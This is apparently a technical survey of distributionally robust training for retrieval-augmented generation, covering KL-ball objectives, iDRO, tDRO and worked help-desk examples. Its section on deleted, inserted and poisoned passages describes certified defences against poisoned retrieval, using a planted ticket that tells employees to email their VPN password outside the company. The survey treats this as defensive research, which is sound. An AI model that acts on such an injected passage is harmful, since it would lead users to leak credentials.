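When the KL ball is centred on the recorded data, retrieval happens inside the loss −log p(y|x) and the ball stays fixed during training. The guarantee is the usual upper bound on risk, which *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes as a conservative way to evaluate a model under shift. The retriever and generator can both learn from this loss, but the adversary can't make retrieval worse.

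The usual RAG loss gives more weight to the passages with the lowest loss. It equals −log E_z|x[exp(−ℓ(x,z))], which is the formula for V(x) with a negative temperature, λ_z = −1. A positive temperature would give more weight to the passages with the highest loss. Applying a KL ball over recorded data to the usual loss therefore trains the system pessimistically about queries but optimistically about passages.

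Storing passages from an earlier retriever also keeps the KL-divergence ball fixed, and it lets the adversary put more weight on bad passages. However, the objective then doesn't depend on the new retriever's parameters, so it can train only the generator.

Centring the KL ball on the current retriever trains both the retriever and the generator, but the ball moves as the retriever changes. Researchers have studied this situation outside RAG as performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the data it encounters. For example, a bank's lending rules affect who applies for loans and how. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) places a KL ball around D(θ), the distribution that a model with parameters θ is expected to produce. The KL dual still holds at each θ. The final model's worst-case risk is an upper bound on its actual risk if the true distribution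 lies within ρ of D(θ) for that model.

Xue and Sun tested the idea on credit scoring, with applicants who alter three of their nine features to get a better score. The robust model had the greatest potential to improve worst-case risk when the strength of the applicants' response could differ widely from the assumed value. In a second experiment, the researchers had to estimate the response from a few observed models, and the non-robust solution was better when the estimate was right. Unlike the bank, RAG developers can compute how a parameter change moves the passage distribution, because that distribution is their own retriever's softmax.

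A common shortcut is to fix the ball, train the model, re-centre the ball on the new model's distribution and repeat. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) formalises this by using one set of parameters for the ball and another for the loss. If the process converges, it reaches a stable point, which *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) describes as a fixed point of retraining. That paper looks for stable points because the optimum is generally hard to find, though a stable point may not be optimal.

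The shortcut of holding the ball fixed fails for this RAG objective because the retriever gets no gradient. Any retriever, however poor, is then stable once the generator has adapted to it, so training has to differentiate through the ball's centre.

Operations research provides some evidence that moving sets can improve results but take longer to solve. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, derived solvable forms for several kinds of set, including φ-divergence sets (another name for f-divergence sets). Some of these forms are non-convex. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, compared moving and fixed sets on a joint stocking and pricing problem and a facility siting problem. The moving sets improved average out-of-sample performance by up to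 11% on the first and up to 7% on the second. Run times were 2 to 25 times as long on the medium and large stocking problems, and 2 to 12 times as long on the siting problems. Their sets restrict the mean and variance of demand rather than KL divergence, so these results are weak evidence of the likely gain or added run time in RAG.

### A better retriever or a better generator

The worst-case objective can change which component a developer should improve. Suppose a query has two candidate passages, and the retriever returns the right one with probability 0.9. The generator's loss is 0.2 with the right passage and 2.0 with the wrong one. Option A improves the retriever, raising the probability to 0.95. Option B retrains the generator, changing its loss to 0.25 with the right passage and 1.0 with the wrong one.

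At λ = 1, the log-mean-exponential for option A is log(0.95e^0.2 + 0.05e^2.0) = 0.425. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls this quantity the entropic risk measure. The other values are:

| | Average loss | Usual RAG loss | Log-mean-exponential, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 0.380 | 0.287 | 0.609 |
| A: better retriever | 0.290 | 0.243 | 0.425 |
| B: better generator | 0.325 | 0.304 | 0.356 |

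A is better on average loss, and B is better on the worst-case objective. On the usual RAG loss, B is worse than even the unchanged system, because that loss mostly reflects how well the generator does with its best passage, and B makes the generator slightly worse with that passage.

When λ is fixed, the adversary reaches a divergence of 0.21 under A but only 0.04 under B. Comparing them at the same radius is fairer, and B still has the lower worst-case risk unless the radius is below about 0.016. At a radius of ρ = 0.1, the worst-case risk is about 0.51 for A and 0.44 for B.

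The result also depends on the ball's centre moving with the retriever. If the ball stayed centred on passages stored at the original 0.9, option A would leave the objective at 0.609, its value before any change to the retriever.

One reason to be wary of B is that a generator can answer correctly from a page that lacks the answer only if it has memorised the answer or can infer it from something else on the page. Memorised answers protect against retrieval errors, but they may be harmful when the company changes its VPN procedure and the generator should follow the new manual. The adversary in this example changes only the passages, so the objective doesn't account for that risk.

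The moving centre also allows training to lower the objective without improving the system. Doubling every retrieval score leaves the ranking of passages unchanged, but it raises the right passage's probability from 0.9 to 0.988 and lowers the starting system's log-mean-exponential from 0.609 to 0.260. If the generator always reads the top-ranked page, or the top ten, its answers are no better. Ordinary training rewards the same overconfidence, but here the overconfidence also puts realistic retrieval errors further outside the ball. A 50/50 split between the passages has a divergence of 0.51 from the original retriever and about 1.5 from the sharpened one.

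Something similar happened in *ARMOR* (Fernando, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a non-robust method that trains a query encoder for telecoms questions and learns the temperature of the retrieval softmax. This temperature, which is separate from λ, fell consistently during training. Fernando and colleagues warn that it can become a shortcut that exaggerates existing score differences, and they add a penalty that keeps the query encoder close to its original version. Fixing the scale of the scores seems a sensible minimum precaution for a worst-case objective.

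### A joint training loop

With the current retriever at the centre and one temperature for queries and passages, a training loop could look like this:

1. Sample a batch of queries x_i with their recorded answers y_i.
2. Retrieve k passages z_ij for each query, and compute their probabilities p_ij with a softmax over those k.
3. Run the generator on each query and passage to get the losses ℓ_ij = −log p(y_i|x_i,z_ij).
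4. Compute the weights q_ij = p_ij exp(ℓ_ij/λ), then divide by their sum over the whole batch.
5. Update the generator with the gradient Σ_ij q_ij ∇ℓ_ij.
6. Update the retriever with the gradient λ Σ_ij q_ij ∇log p_ij.
7. If the radius is fixed, adjust λ towards it.
8. If the passage encoder is being trained, re-encode the collection and rebuild the index at intervals.

Steps 5 and 6 are both descent steps that treat the weights as constants. Step 6 lowers a passage's score if its share of the query's weight is greater than its retrieval probability. In the two-passage example, the wrong passage starts with a retrieval probability of 0.10 and gets 40% of the weight, so its gradient is 0.30, compared with 0.08 under the usual RAG loss. The worst-case objective therefore pushes the retriever away from the wrong passage much more strongly.

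Published work contains most of these steps but does not combine them. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* uses an exponentially weighted loss in a standard reinforcement-learning update of a language model, without retrieval. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the retriever and generator jointly, but does not optimize for the worst case. An auxiliary retriever, given both the query and the correct answer, proposes passages. A sampling rule accepts or rejects them, and the accepted passages serve as labels for updating all the models.

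Their sampler is designed to draw passages in proportion to p(z|x) p(y|x,z), whereas the loop above would need to draw them in proportion to p(z|x) / p(y|x,z) at λ = 1. That ratio has no upper limit, so estimates based on it are likely to be much noisier.

The change also undermines the standard approximation of ignoring passages outside the top k. That approximation is reasonable in the usual RAG loss, where a passage with probability 0.001 can contribute at most 0.001 to the sum. In the worst-case sum, the same passage with a loss of 10 contributes 0.001 × e^10, or about 22, compared with 1.8 for the whole two-passage example. Restricting the adversary to the top k therefore substantively changes which errors count. The restriction is probably a good one, since an adversary free to use the entire collection would use up its allowed KL divergence on pages no user would ever see.

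Rebuilding the index takes the most compute. Cao and colleagues kept the passage encoder fixed in their main experiments. When they did train it, training stopped each time they rebuilt the index of 24 million Wikipedia passages. Shi and colleagues avoid rebuilds by fetching candidates with an off-the-shelf retriever and training a selector to choose among them. *CLaRa* (2025) avoids them by training its query side and generator over frozen, compressed document vectors. In either design, the adversary could reweight only what the fixed part of the system makes available.

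Joint training can also be unstable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting from a pre-trained retriever, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) lists retrieval collapse and feedback between the two components among the risks. The worst-case objective adds its own feedback effect. After option B, the gradient on the wrong passage falls from 0.30 to 0.09 because the generator now handles that passage better. A generator that learns quickly could therefore leave the retriever with little gradient to learn from.

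It is unclear whether joint training is worth these difficulties, even in the average case. Cao and colleagues report a 4.1% relative gain over an earlier joint method in exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA. But *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that independent, joint and two-phase training performed similarly with suitable learning rates. A fair test of the loop above would therefore compare it with a robust retriever and a robust generator trained separately.

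The closest published method to an adversary over passages is *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026). It trains a selector to find evidence at the limit of what the current generator can handle, freezes the selector, trains the generator on that evidence, and repeats. After training, developers discard the selector and use a standard retriever. The method has no KL ball, so it gives no bound for a stated amount of shift, and it doesn't improve the deployed retriever.

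### Deleted, inserted and poisoned passages

Deleting pages from a collection keeps the passage distribution inside a KL ball of some finite radius. If the deleted pages had total probability m for a query, the softmax over the remaining pages has a divergence of −log(1 − m) from the old one. Removing pages with a tenth of the probability gives a divergence of 0.105 nats, and removing a page with nine-tenths gives 2.3 nats.

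Suppose instead that an attacker inserts a ticket telling employees to reset their VPN password by emailing the old one to an outside address. The ticket had zero probability under the nominal distribution, so any retrieval of it makes the divergence infinite. A legitimate new manual page has the same effect.

*From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) uses KL for statistical error and total variation for corruption. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. If the malicious ticket takes 20% of the retrieval probability, the total variation is 0.2, whatever the ticket contains. But with an unbounded loss, even a tiny allowance for corruption makes the worst-case risk infinite, so a RAG developer would have to cap the loss, −log p(y|x,z), before using a set that allows for corruption.

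Certified defences assume a limit on how many of the passages retrieved for a query are corrupted, and don't use distributions. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the language model answer from each retrieved document separately. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, using the search ranking to break ties, and generates the final answer from that set.

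If the contradiction checks are perfect and the attacker controls fewer than half of the documents, the set contains exactly the clean ones. If the checks are imperfect, the theorem requires that at most a fifth of the documents be malicious, and the chance of keeping a malicious one shrinks exponentially as the number retrieved grows. But the conditions are demanding. With eight clean documents, the rate at which the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two of them must be below 6.25%, and this limit falls as the number of clean documents rises.

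Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, instead form every subset of n passages from the K retrieved and look for a subset whose vector lies close to those of more than half of the others. Their defence relies on most subsets being clean. With K = 10 and n = 3, one poisoned passage leaves 84 of the 120 subsets clean, but two leave only 56, which is less than half. The certificate limits how far poisoning can move the combined vector that the generator receives, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In a test on the MS MARCO question set with 20% of retrieved texts poisoned, accuracy was 71% and attacks succeeded 1% of the time.

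These guarantees complement a KL bound. They hold whatever text the corrupted passages contain, but they don't cover a change in the query mix, and they don't train the retriever or the generator. Methods with these guarantees can also reject legitimate updates. If one new manual page gives the current VPN procedure and four old tickets give the previous one, Shen and colleagues' method keeps the tickets and discards the manual page.

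## Training the retriever on its hardest kinds of query

The joint objective still needs testing on a full system, but researchers have already trained retrievers separately from generators to handle unfamiliar queries. A retriever can be much less precise on a kind of question it wasn't trained on. In *On the Robustness of Generative Retrieval Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested DPR, an early dense retriever (one that compares queries and passages as vectors). When trained on web-search questions, DPR had a precision of 29% on trivia questions, compared with 43% when trained on trivia questions. Swapping two words in each web-search question cut its precision on those questions from 54% to 31%.

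If the training data contain a few trivia questions, worst-case training can raise their weight. This requires comparing losses between kinds of query, which is difficult with a retriever's loss.

### A loss that depends on the negatives

Each example in contrastive training has a query q, a passage d⁺ that answers it (the positive) and some passages that don't (the negatives, d⁻). The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

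ℓ = −log [ exp(s(q,d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q,d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q,d⁻)/τ) ) ]

where s is the inner product of the two vectors. The number τ is the contrastive temperature, which is separate from the temperature λ of the KL constraint.

Developers get negatives from two main sources. In-batch negatives are the positives of the other queries in the same batch, so they take almost no extra computation. Hard negatives are passages that another search system ranked highly for the query but that are not labeled as relevant.

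Suppose the VPN manual page scores 8 for the query "How do I reset my VPN password?", and τ is 1. If the only negative is an expenses page with a score of 2, the loss is 0.002. If the only negative is the Wi-Fi password page, with a score of 7, the same retriever has a loss of 0.31. The loss also depends on the number of negatives. A retriever that scores every passage equally has a loss of 0.69 with one negative and 7.6 with 2,047.

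Real datasets differ just as much. Ma and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter retriever on 25 datasets in equal proportions. Its average loss was 3.93 on Yahoo Answers, 1.33 on the web-search questions of MS MARCO, and 0.016 on a set of paraphrased Wikipedia sentences. With λ = 1, the KL formula would multiply the probability of a typical Yahoo example by a factor 13 times as large as the factor for a typical MS MARCO example. Some of the gap may exist because many answers fit a Yahoo question's title equally well, and extra training can't fix that.

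Hard negatives also bring back the problem of wrong labels. If a passage answers the query but is not labeled as relevant, ranking it highly looks like a severe error by the retriever, and DRO would give the example a high weight. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that prepare training data, treats this problem as a central difficulty and gives its agents a separate language model to check whether the negatives they find are really irrelevant.

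### The KL ball inside ordinary training

Contrastive training already contains a worst-case problem, though it concerns the negatives rather than the queries. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved this for a common version of InfoNCE that leaves the positive out of the denominator. Multiplying that loss by τ gives, up to a constant,

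−s(q,d⁺) + τ log E[exp(s(q,d⁻)/τ)]

where the average is over the negatives. The second term is the KL dual, with a negative's score in place of the loss and τ in place of λ. Minimising it lowers the average score of the negatives under the worst distribution in a KL ball around the one that supplied them.

The radius of this ball is roughly the variance of the negative scores divided by 2τ², so halving τ makes the radius about four times as large. Ma and colleagues used τ = 0.002, which gives a negative that scores 0.01 higher than another nearly 150 times its weight.

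On STL10, an image dataset, Wu and colleagues raised accuracy from 81.1% to 87.9% by lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.2. This was about as accurate as two methods designed to correct for false negatives, which are items that training wrongly treats as different from the query. Surprisingly, the best τ fell as the share of false negatives rose, even though a low τ puts the most weight on high-scoring negatives, which are the most likely to be false. Wu and colleagues argue that with more false negatives, the ball has to be larger to include the ideal distribution of negatives. Their argument is about an upper bound on the loss, so it doesn't establish why accuracy improved.

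Wu and colleagues also concede that the worst case gives hard negatives too much weight, and they propose an adjusted loss that shifts some of that weight elsewhere. They tested on images, sentences and graphs, but not on passage retrieval.

For the help desk, this ball covers changes to which wrong pages compete with the right one. It offers no protection if queries about expense claims become common, because the adversary can't change the queries. A method has to reweight the queries as well to protect against that.

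### Reweighting clusters of queries

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *COCO-DR*, trained a retriever on MS MARCO and tested it on the 18 tasks of the BEIR benchmark, which range from coronavirus research to personal finance. They used none of the tasks' queries or labels in training. They did use the document collections, which is reasonable because a search index can't be built without them.

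Their method has two stages. The first, COCO, continues pretraining a BERT language model on the BEIR and MS MARCO collections. Two separate passages from one document form a positive pair, and passages from other documents serve as negatives. This stage deals directly with new documents, which reweighting old examples can't do.

The second stage trains the retriever on MS MARCO queries with what Yu and colleagues call implicit DRO, or iDRO. The algorithm groups the queries into 50 clusters according to their vectors. It then minimises

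Σ_i α_i ω_i ℓ_i

where ℓ_i is the loss on cluster i. The first weight, α_i, is proportional to ℓ_i^0.25, so a cluster with 16 times the loss gets only twice the weight. The second starts from its previous value and changes at each step according to

ω_i ∝ previous ω_i × exp( (1/c) Σ_j r_ij ), with r_ij = (ℓ_i ℓ_j)^0.25 ∇ℓ_i·∇ℓ_j

The constant c controls how fast the weights change. The inner product ∇ℓ_i·∇ℓ_j is positive when a training step on cluster i also lowers the loss on cluster j. The rule therefore gives more weight to clusters whose training also lowers the loss on the others.

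This can lower the weight on the hardest cluster. Suppose accounts and software each have a loss of 1.0, visas have a loss of 2.0, and all three gradients have length one. The inner product is 0.8 between the accounts and software gradients, −0.6 between accounts and visas, and zero between software and visas. Starting from equal weights with c = 1, one update gives software 55% of the weight, accounts 27% and visas 18%. Including α raises visas only to 21%. A KL adversary with λ = 1 would give visas 58%.

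So iDRO isn't worst-case training in the strict sense. Its ω weights maximise the expected fall in total loss, not the loss itself.

Yu and colleagues removed each stage in turn to isolate its effect. The scores below are nDCG@10 averaged over the BEIR tasks. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Training | Base model (110M parameters) | Large model (335M parameters) |
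|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0.440 | 0.460 |
| iDRO only | 0.447 | 0.463 |
| COCO only | 0.457 | 0.478 |
| Both | 0.462 | 0.484 |

Pretraining on the target documents (COCO) added between 0.015 and 0.021, while reweighting the queries (iDRO) added between 0.003 and 0.007, so pretraining helped at least about three times as much. The full method outperformed each version with one stage missing by a statistically significant margin.

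The gain from iDRO was also uneven. When Yu and colleagues added it to the base model after COCO, 12 tasks improved, four got worse and two stayed the same. Three tasks (SciFact, TREC-COVID and ArguAna) account for about 70% of the total improvement, and TREC-COVID has only 50 test queries. On the three tasks where the retriever was weakest, one score rose by 0.002, one fell by 0.001 and one didn't change. We can't compare nDCG between tasks exactly, but one would hope that a method meant to protect the weakest cases would help these tasks more.

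Yu and colleagues also tried Group DRO on the same clusters, starting from the same pretrained model. It averaged 0.459, compared with 0.457 without reweighting and 0.462 with iDRO. They explain that Group DRO neglects the groups with lower loss, so it improves the worst group at the expense of the average. That is plausible, but they don't report worst-group scores for Group DRO or iDRO.

Each BEIR task was matched to its closest MS MARCO cluster to check how iDRO works. Training loss had improved on 12 of the 18 clusters, and tasks tended to gain more when their nearest cluster had improved more. For example, iDRO improved results for a query about how long the coronavirus lives outside the body and for a similar MS MARCO query about hepatitis C.

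This supports the idea that gains on old queries carry over to similar new ones, but it is weak evidence of robustness. If each cluster were equally likely to improve or get worse, 12 or more would improve about 12% of the time. The result also measures training loss rather than accuracy on fresh MS MARCO queries. Yu and colleagues chose the clusters because they were close to BEIR, so we can't tell from the count whether the rarest or hardest of the 50 clusters improved. They acknowledge that no theory connects robustness on rare clusters with accuracy on new tasks.

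### Reweighting whole datasets

Developers usually train larger retrievers on many datasets at once and have to decide how much of each to use. In task-level DRO (tDRO), Ma and colleagues treat each dataset as a group and learn the proportions.

Two features of ordinary retriever training make group DRO harder to apply. The first is the difference in loss scales described above. The second is that developers often fill each batch from a single dataset, so that the in-batch negatives are plausible wrong answers for its queries, but group DRO needs several groups in a batch to compare. *OmniEVIE* (2026), an embedding model for text, images and video, still uses single-dataset batches across 57 datasets.

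Ma and colleagues get around both problems by learning the weights separately:

1. Train a reference retriever with 0.5 billion parameters, sampling all 25 datasets equally.
2. Start a second retriever of the same size, the proxy, and give it batches that mix all the datasets. Use only hard negatives.
3. For each dataset g, divide the proxy's average loss by the reference retriever's average loss on the same examples. The result is M_g.
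4. Multiply the dataset's weight by exp(0.02 M_g), with some normalisation for stability, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
5. Update the proxy on the weighted loss, and repeat steps 2 to 5 for 1,000 steps.
6. Use the final weights to choose the training data for other retrievers, which then train in the ordinary way with one dataset per batch.

In step 4, M_g is the gradient of the objective with respect to the dataset's weight. Dividing by the reference loss puts these gradients on a common scale. To measure the effect of this division, Ma and colleagues compared it with two alternatives, using the learned weights as sampling proportions to train a 0.5-billion-parameter retriever. The scores are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100, and MIRACL is a benchmark in 18 languages.

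| Measure used to set the weights | Weight on Yahoo | BEIR | MIRACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal sampling) | 4% | 47.5 | 45.8 |
| Proxy loss | 19% | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| Proxy loss minus reference loss | 15% | 47.5 | 45.3 |
| Proxy loss divided by reference loss | 8% | 48.3 | 49.1 |

Without the division, Yahoo dominates the mix. With it, a dataset on which both retrievers have a loss of 4 gets the same ratio as one on which both have a loss of 0.02. If every retriever does badly on visa questions, their high loss alone doesn't lead tDRO to give them more weight. This is sensible when the losses come from ambiguous labels, but less so when employees need better answers about visas.

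*Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026), a medical-imaging paper, avoids the extra reference model by dividing each task's loss by its own recent average. It then caps any task's weight at 30%. This method takes less compute, but a task whose loss stays high has a ratio of one and gets no extra weight for being hard.

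Ma and colleagues used the tDRO weights in two ways, either keeping the top-weighted 70% of datasets or sampling all of them in the learned proportions. They trained six language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The average gains over equal sampling, in points, were:

| Use of the weights | MIRACL (nDCG@10) | MKQA (right page in top 100) | BEIR (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 70% of datasets | +2.6 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
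| Sample in learned proportions | +2.4 | +1.3 | +0.4 |

In MKQA, the retriever has to match queries in 25 languages with English Wikipedia passages. The gains on these two multilingual benchmarks are fairly consistent across models. On BEIR, which is in English, the Mistral and Llama 3 models (7 and 8 billion parameters) gained at most 0.2 points. A Qwen model of similar size gained 1.0 points from keeping the top 70% of datasets, but only 0.1 from the learned proportions.

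Part of the MIRACL gain may come from more training on MIRACL data. MIRACL's own training set was among the 25 datasets, and tDRO raised its share from 4% to 13%. That should improve the benchmark score whether or not the retriever has become more robust to unfamiliar data.

Conversely, the weight of the Quora duplicate-question dataset fell from 4% to 0.2%, and scores on BEIR's Quora task dropped for all six models under both uses of the weights. The 8-billion-parameter model also lost 6.3 points on ArguAna, a task about finding counterarguments, when Ma and colleagues trained it on the learned proportions.

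The results for the lowest-scoring language are mixed. With equal sampling, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored lowest on Hindi, with 29.4 on MIRACL. Under tDRO, its average rose by about three points, but its Hindi score stayed between 29.2 and 29.6. For the 8-billion-parameter model, keeping the top 70% of datasets raised the lowest language score from 50.2 to 53.5.

The data reduction of up to 30% that Ma and colleagues report refers to the number of datasets. The dropped datasets, which tDRO ranked lowest, were mostly small and, by the listed sizes, contain only about 13% of the training pairs. Training still ran for 1,000 steps with the same batch size, so dropping them saves data preparation but not computing time. The weights do seem informative, because training on the bottom half of the datasets instead cut the BEIR score by 2.3 points.

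The paper criticises developers for setting dataset proportions by hand, but its experiments compare tDRO only with equal sampling. An experienced developer might also have given more weight to MIRACL and less to the paraphrase datasets, and it is still unknown whether tDRO would beat those choices. *AutoDataBench* suggests that choosing proportions is far from a solved problem, since it includes a task in which AI agents must balance 818,000 pairs from different sources, using at most 600,000 in each training run.

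### Where KL divergence enters

Neither iDRO nor tDRO puts a KL ball around the training queries. KL has a different role in each part of these methods:

| Part | What it reweights | Role of KL | KL ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | Negatives for a query | Implicit, with τ as the temperature | Over negatives only |
| iDRO, α | Query clusters | None | No |
| iDRO, ω | Query clusters | Penalty on the change since the last step | No |
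| tDRO | Datasets | No explicit term | No |

The KL penalty in iDRO keeps the weights from changing sharply between one step and the next, but it doesn't limit how far they can move over a whole run. The tDRO update has the same effect, because multiplying the weights by an exponential solves an optimization problem with a KL penalty on the change from the previous weights.

tDRO's final weights have a KL divergence of about 0.51 nats from equal weights. This value resulted from the step size, the 1,000 steps and the ratios along the way, not from a radius set in advance. A longer run could have ended much further from equal weights, so the result carries no guarantee for every mix within 0.51 nats.

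A more recent method uses a KL penalty when the system answers a query, without training the retriever at all. Segal and Ambati (2026), in *JKO-RAG*, start with 200 candidate passages and a probability distribution p over them. At each step they solve

p_new = argmin_p { F(p) + D(p, p_old)/(2h) }

where F is low when p favours relevant passages and avoids near-duplicates. The term D penalises moving away from the previous distribution, and a larger h weakens the penalty. After a few steps, the system returns the passages with the highest probability.

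Segal and Ambati compare two choices of D, KL divergence and a Wasserstein-type distance in which passages with similar vectors count as close. With tuned settings, the two versions ranked passages about equally well on five BEIR datasets. Their nDCG@10 was 0.712 and 0.713 on SciFact, and the largest difference was 0.008, on TREC-COVID.

The versions differed more in stability. When the researchers edited the queries, the Wasserstein version's distribution moved 22% to 38% less than the KL version's on four datasets. In another test, they added ten misleading passages that resembled correct ones to each set of SciFact candidates. These passages made up 21% of the top ten under the Wasserstein version, 43% under the KL version and 38% under an ordinary reranker, so the KL penalty gave no protection here.

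There are several reasons to be cautious about the stability result. The edits that Segal and Ambati call paraphrases were small: dropping a common word, adding a hedging phrase, or removing capitals and punctuation. They measured movement with the same type of distance that the Wasserstein version penalises. They also ran the stability test with a stronger penalty (h = 0.5 instead of 2.0), and in an ablation on SciFact at that setting, the KL version ranked passages better, at 0.713 against 0.695. The stability gap shrinks as h grows, so a developer who tunes for ranking loses much of it.

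In a test on 25 SciFact queries, the KL version could also withstand a change in the relevance scores about three times as large before its top ten passages changed. Segal and Ambati consider this less important because they see the language model as using a weighted set of evidence, but most generators receive the passages as plain text without weights. For the help desk, whether the VPN page is in the prompt matters more than whether its probability is 0.3 or 0.2. The experiments measured only the ranking, not whether either version improves the answers.

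Neither version has an adversary or a set of distributions to guard against, so neither is DRO, even with the KL penalty.

### Newer embedding models and rerankers

A limited search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that trains an embedding model or a reranker against a KL ball, but one may exist. The closest recent work on DRO concerns language models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) modifies Group DRO for tasks with structured outputs. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its loss per group was on average 34% lower than standard Group DRO's. This result may not carry over to retrieval, because contrastive losses depend on negative examples and STaR-DRO's losses don't.

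Recent papers on retrievers pursue robustness by other means. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) uses separate training terms for robustness and ordinary accuracy, and adjusts their balance at each step. It reports up to 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than standard training within a certain range. The method optimizes the trade-off between these two goals, so it doesn't bound the loss on any set of distributions.

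*Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) replaces the contrastive loss with rewards for good rankings or good answers. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning, it beat InfoNCE on average for both embedding models tested. In a RAG setting, the researchers trained only the query encoder, and both retrieval and answers improved on average across seven question-answering datasets. The method maximises average reward, but its rewards could also help with worst-case training. A score such as nDCG lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on which negatives were in the batch, so it would avoid part of the scale problem that Ma and colleagues had to correct.

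Rerankers face another kind of shift when a developer replaces the retriever that supplies their candidates. *GroupRank* (2025) tests this with three first-stage settings. With the strongest retriever, a reranker that outputs an ordered list cut the average score from 63.4 to 45.3, while GroupRank, which gives each passage a score, raised it to 64.9. The paper attributes the difference to GroupRank's scores being easier to combine with the retriever's. The "groups" in its name are sets of passages that the model reads together and are unrelated to Group DRO.

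The two main reweighting experiments also used models that are no longer current. Yu and colleagues used BERT, and Ma and colleagues used Qwen1.5, Mistral and Llama 3. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) puts newer models such as Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Octen-Embedding-8B among the most robust. tDRO's gains on BEIR were close to zero for the two models that already scored highest there. It would therefore probably help these newer models little on English queries, and somewhat more on languages that are scarce in the training data.

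## Training the generator for bad retrieval and unfamiliar prompts

Even a well-trained retriever sometimes returns the wrong page. Worst-case training can prepare the generator for this, but a KL adversary only reweights examples already in the training data, so a developer first has to add examples with wrong pages.

### Four kinds of passage for one question

Suppose employees reset their VPN passwords in a phone app. For the question "How do I reset my VPN password?", a developer can create four training examples that differ only in their passages and target answers:

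| Passages | Example | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The manual page with the steps | The steps |
| Partly relevant | A page that mentions the app but leaves out the steps | "Use the phone app, but these pages don't give the steps" |
| Irrelevant | The Wi-Fi password page | "These pages don't cover VPN passwords" |
| False | A ticket telling employees to email their old password to an outside address | A warning that the ticket is unreliable |

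Relevant and irrelevant passages can come from labelled search results. Deleting sentences from a relevant passage makes it partly relevant, and a language model can write false passages.

The target answers matter as much as the passages. If the target answer paired with the Wi-Fi page were still the VPN steps, training would reward the generator for memorising those steps.

Real prompts often mix these kinds. The generator should still give the steps when it receives both the manual page and the false ticket, so mixed lists need their own group.

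### How the weights change fine-tuning

Ignoring mixed lists, suppose that 70% of the training examples have relevant passages, 15% partly relevant, 10% irrelevant and 5% false. Ordinary fine-tuning weights each case by its share. The table compares these weights with the KL weights and those from Group DRO, which here starts from equal weights and uses a step size of 1.

| | Relevant | Partly relevant | Irrelevant | False |
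|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| KL weights, λ = 1 | 40% | 13% | 21% | 26% |
| Group DRO, after one update | 7% | 10% | 24% | 59% |

The KL weights correspond to a radius of 0.34. They give false passages five times as much weight as ordinary fine-tuning does, but relevant passages still get the most weight. Group DRO, which does not account for how common each type of passage is in training, gives false passages more than half the weight after one update.

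The developer invented the bad cases and chose their 5% share, which may be far from the rate at which the help desk retrieves false pages. A radius of 0.34 around this mix means little unless the mix resembles real retrieval logs.

Logs rarely record which kind of passage each query received. An alternative is to group examples by how well the generator does on them, as *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* does with maths problems. The researchers sorted problems into bins by how often at least one of eight attempts had recently succeeded. A problem changed bins only if its success rate crossed the boundary by a set margin, which stopped it from moving back and forth by chance. The adversary then gave more weight to bins with a high running average loss.

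On the MATH benchmark, the smoothed version of Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. A simpler version reached 37.7%, but it concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, compared with about 24 for the smoothed version. Across three Qwen3 models, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose by a relative 9% to 13%. The researchers compared the runs at their best checkpoints, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

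For RAG, the same method could group pairs of questions and passage lists by the generator's success rate. It would also catch pages labelled relevant that the generator couldn't use. However, the reinforcement learning in that paper standardises rewards across the attempts at each prompt. If every attempt fails, the standardised rewards are all zero, and the prompt hardly affects the loss given to the adversary. A generator that always repeated the false ticket could therefore go uncorrected. Supervised fine-tuning has the opposite problem, because a case the generator always gets wrong has a very high loss.

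This recipe for RAG has been derived but still needs testing, because the experiments with divergence-based DRO on language models have used prompts without retrieved passages.

### Preference tuning in a KL ball

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to a prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss on a pair is

ℓ = −log σ( β log[π(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁺|x)] − β log[π(a⁻|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)] )

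Here a⁺ is the preferred response, a⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ the logistic function. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

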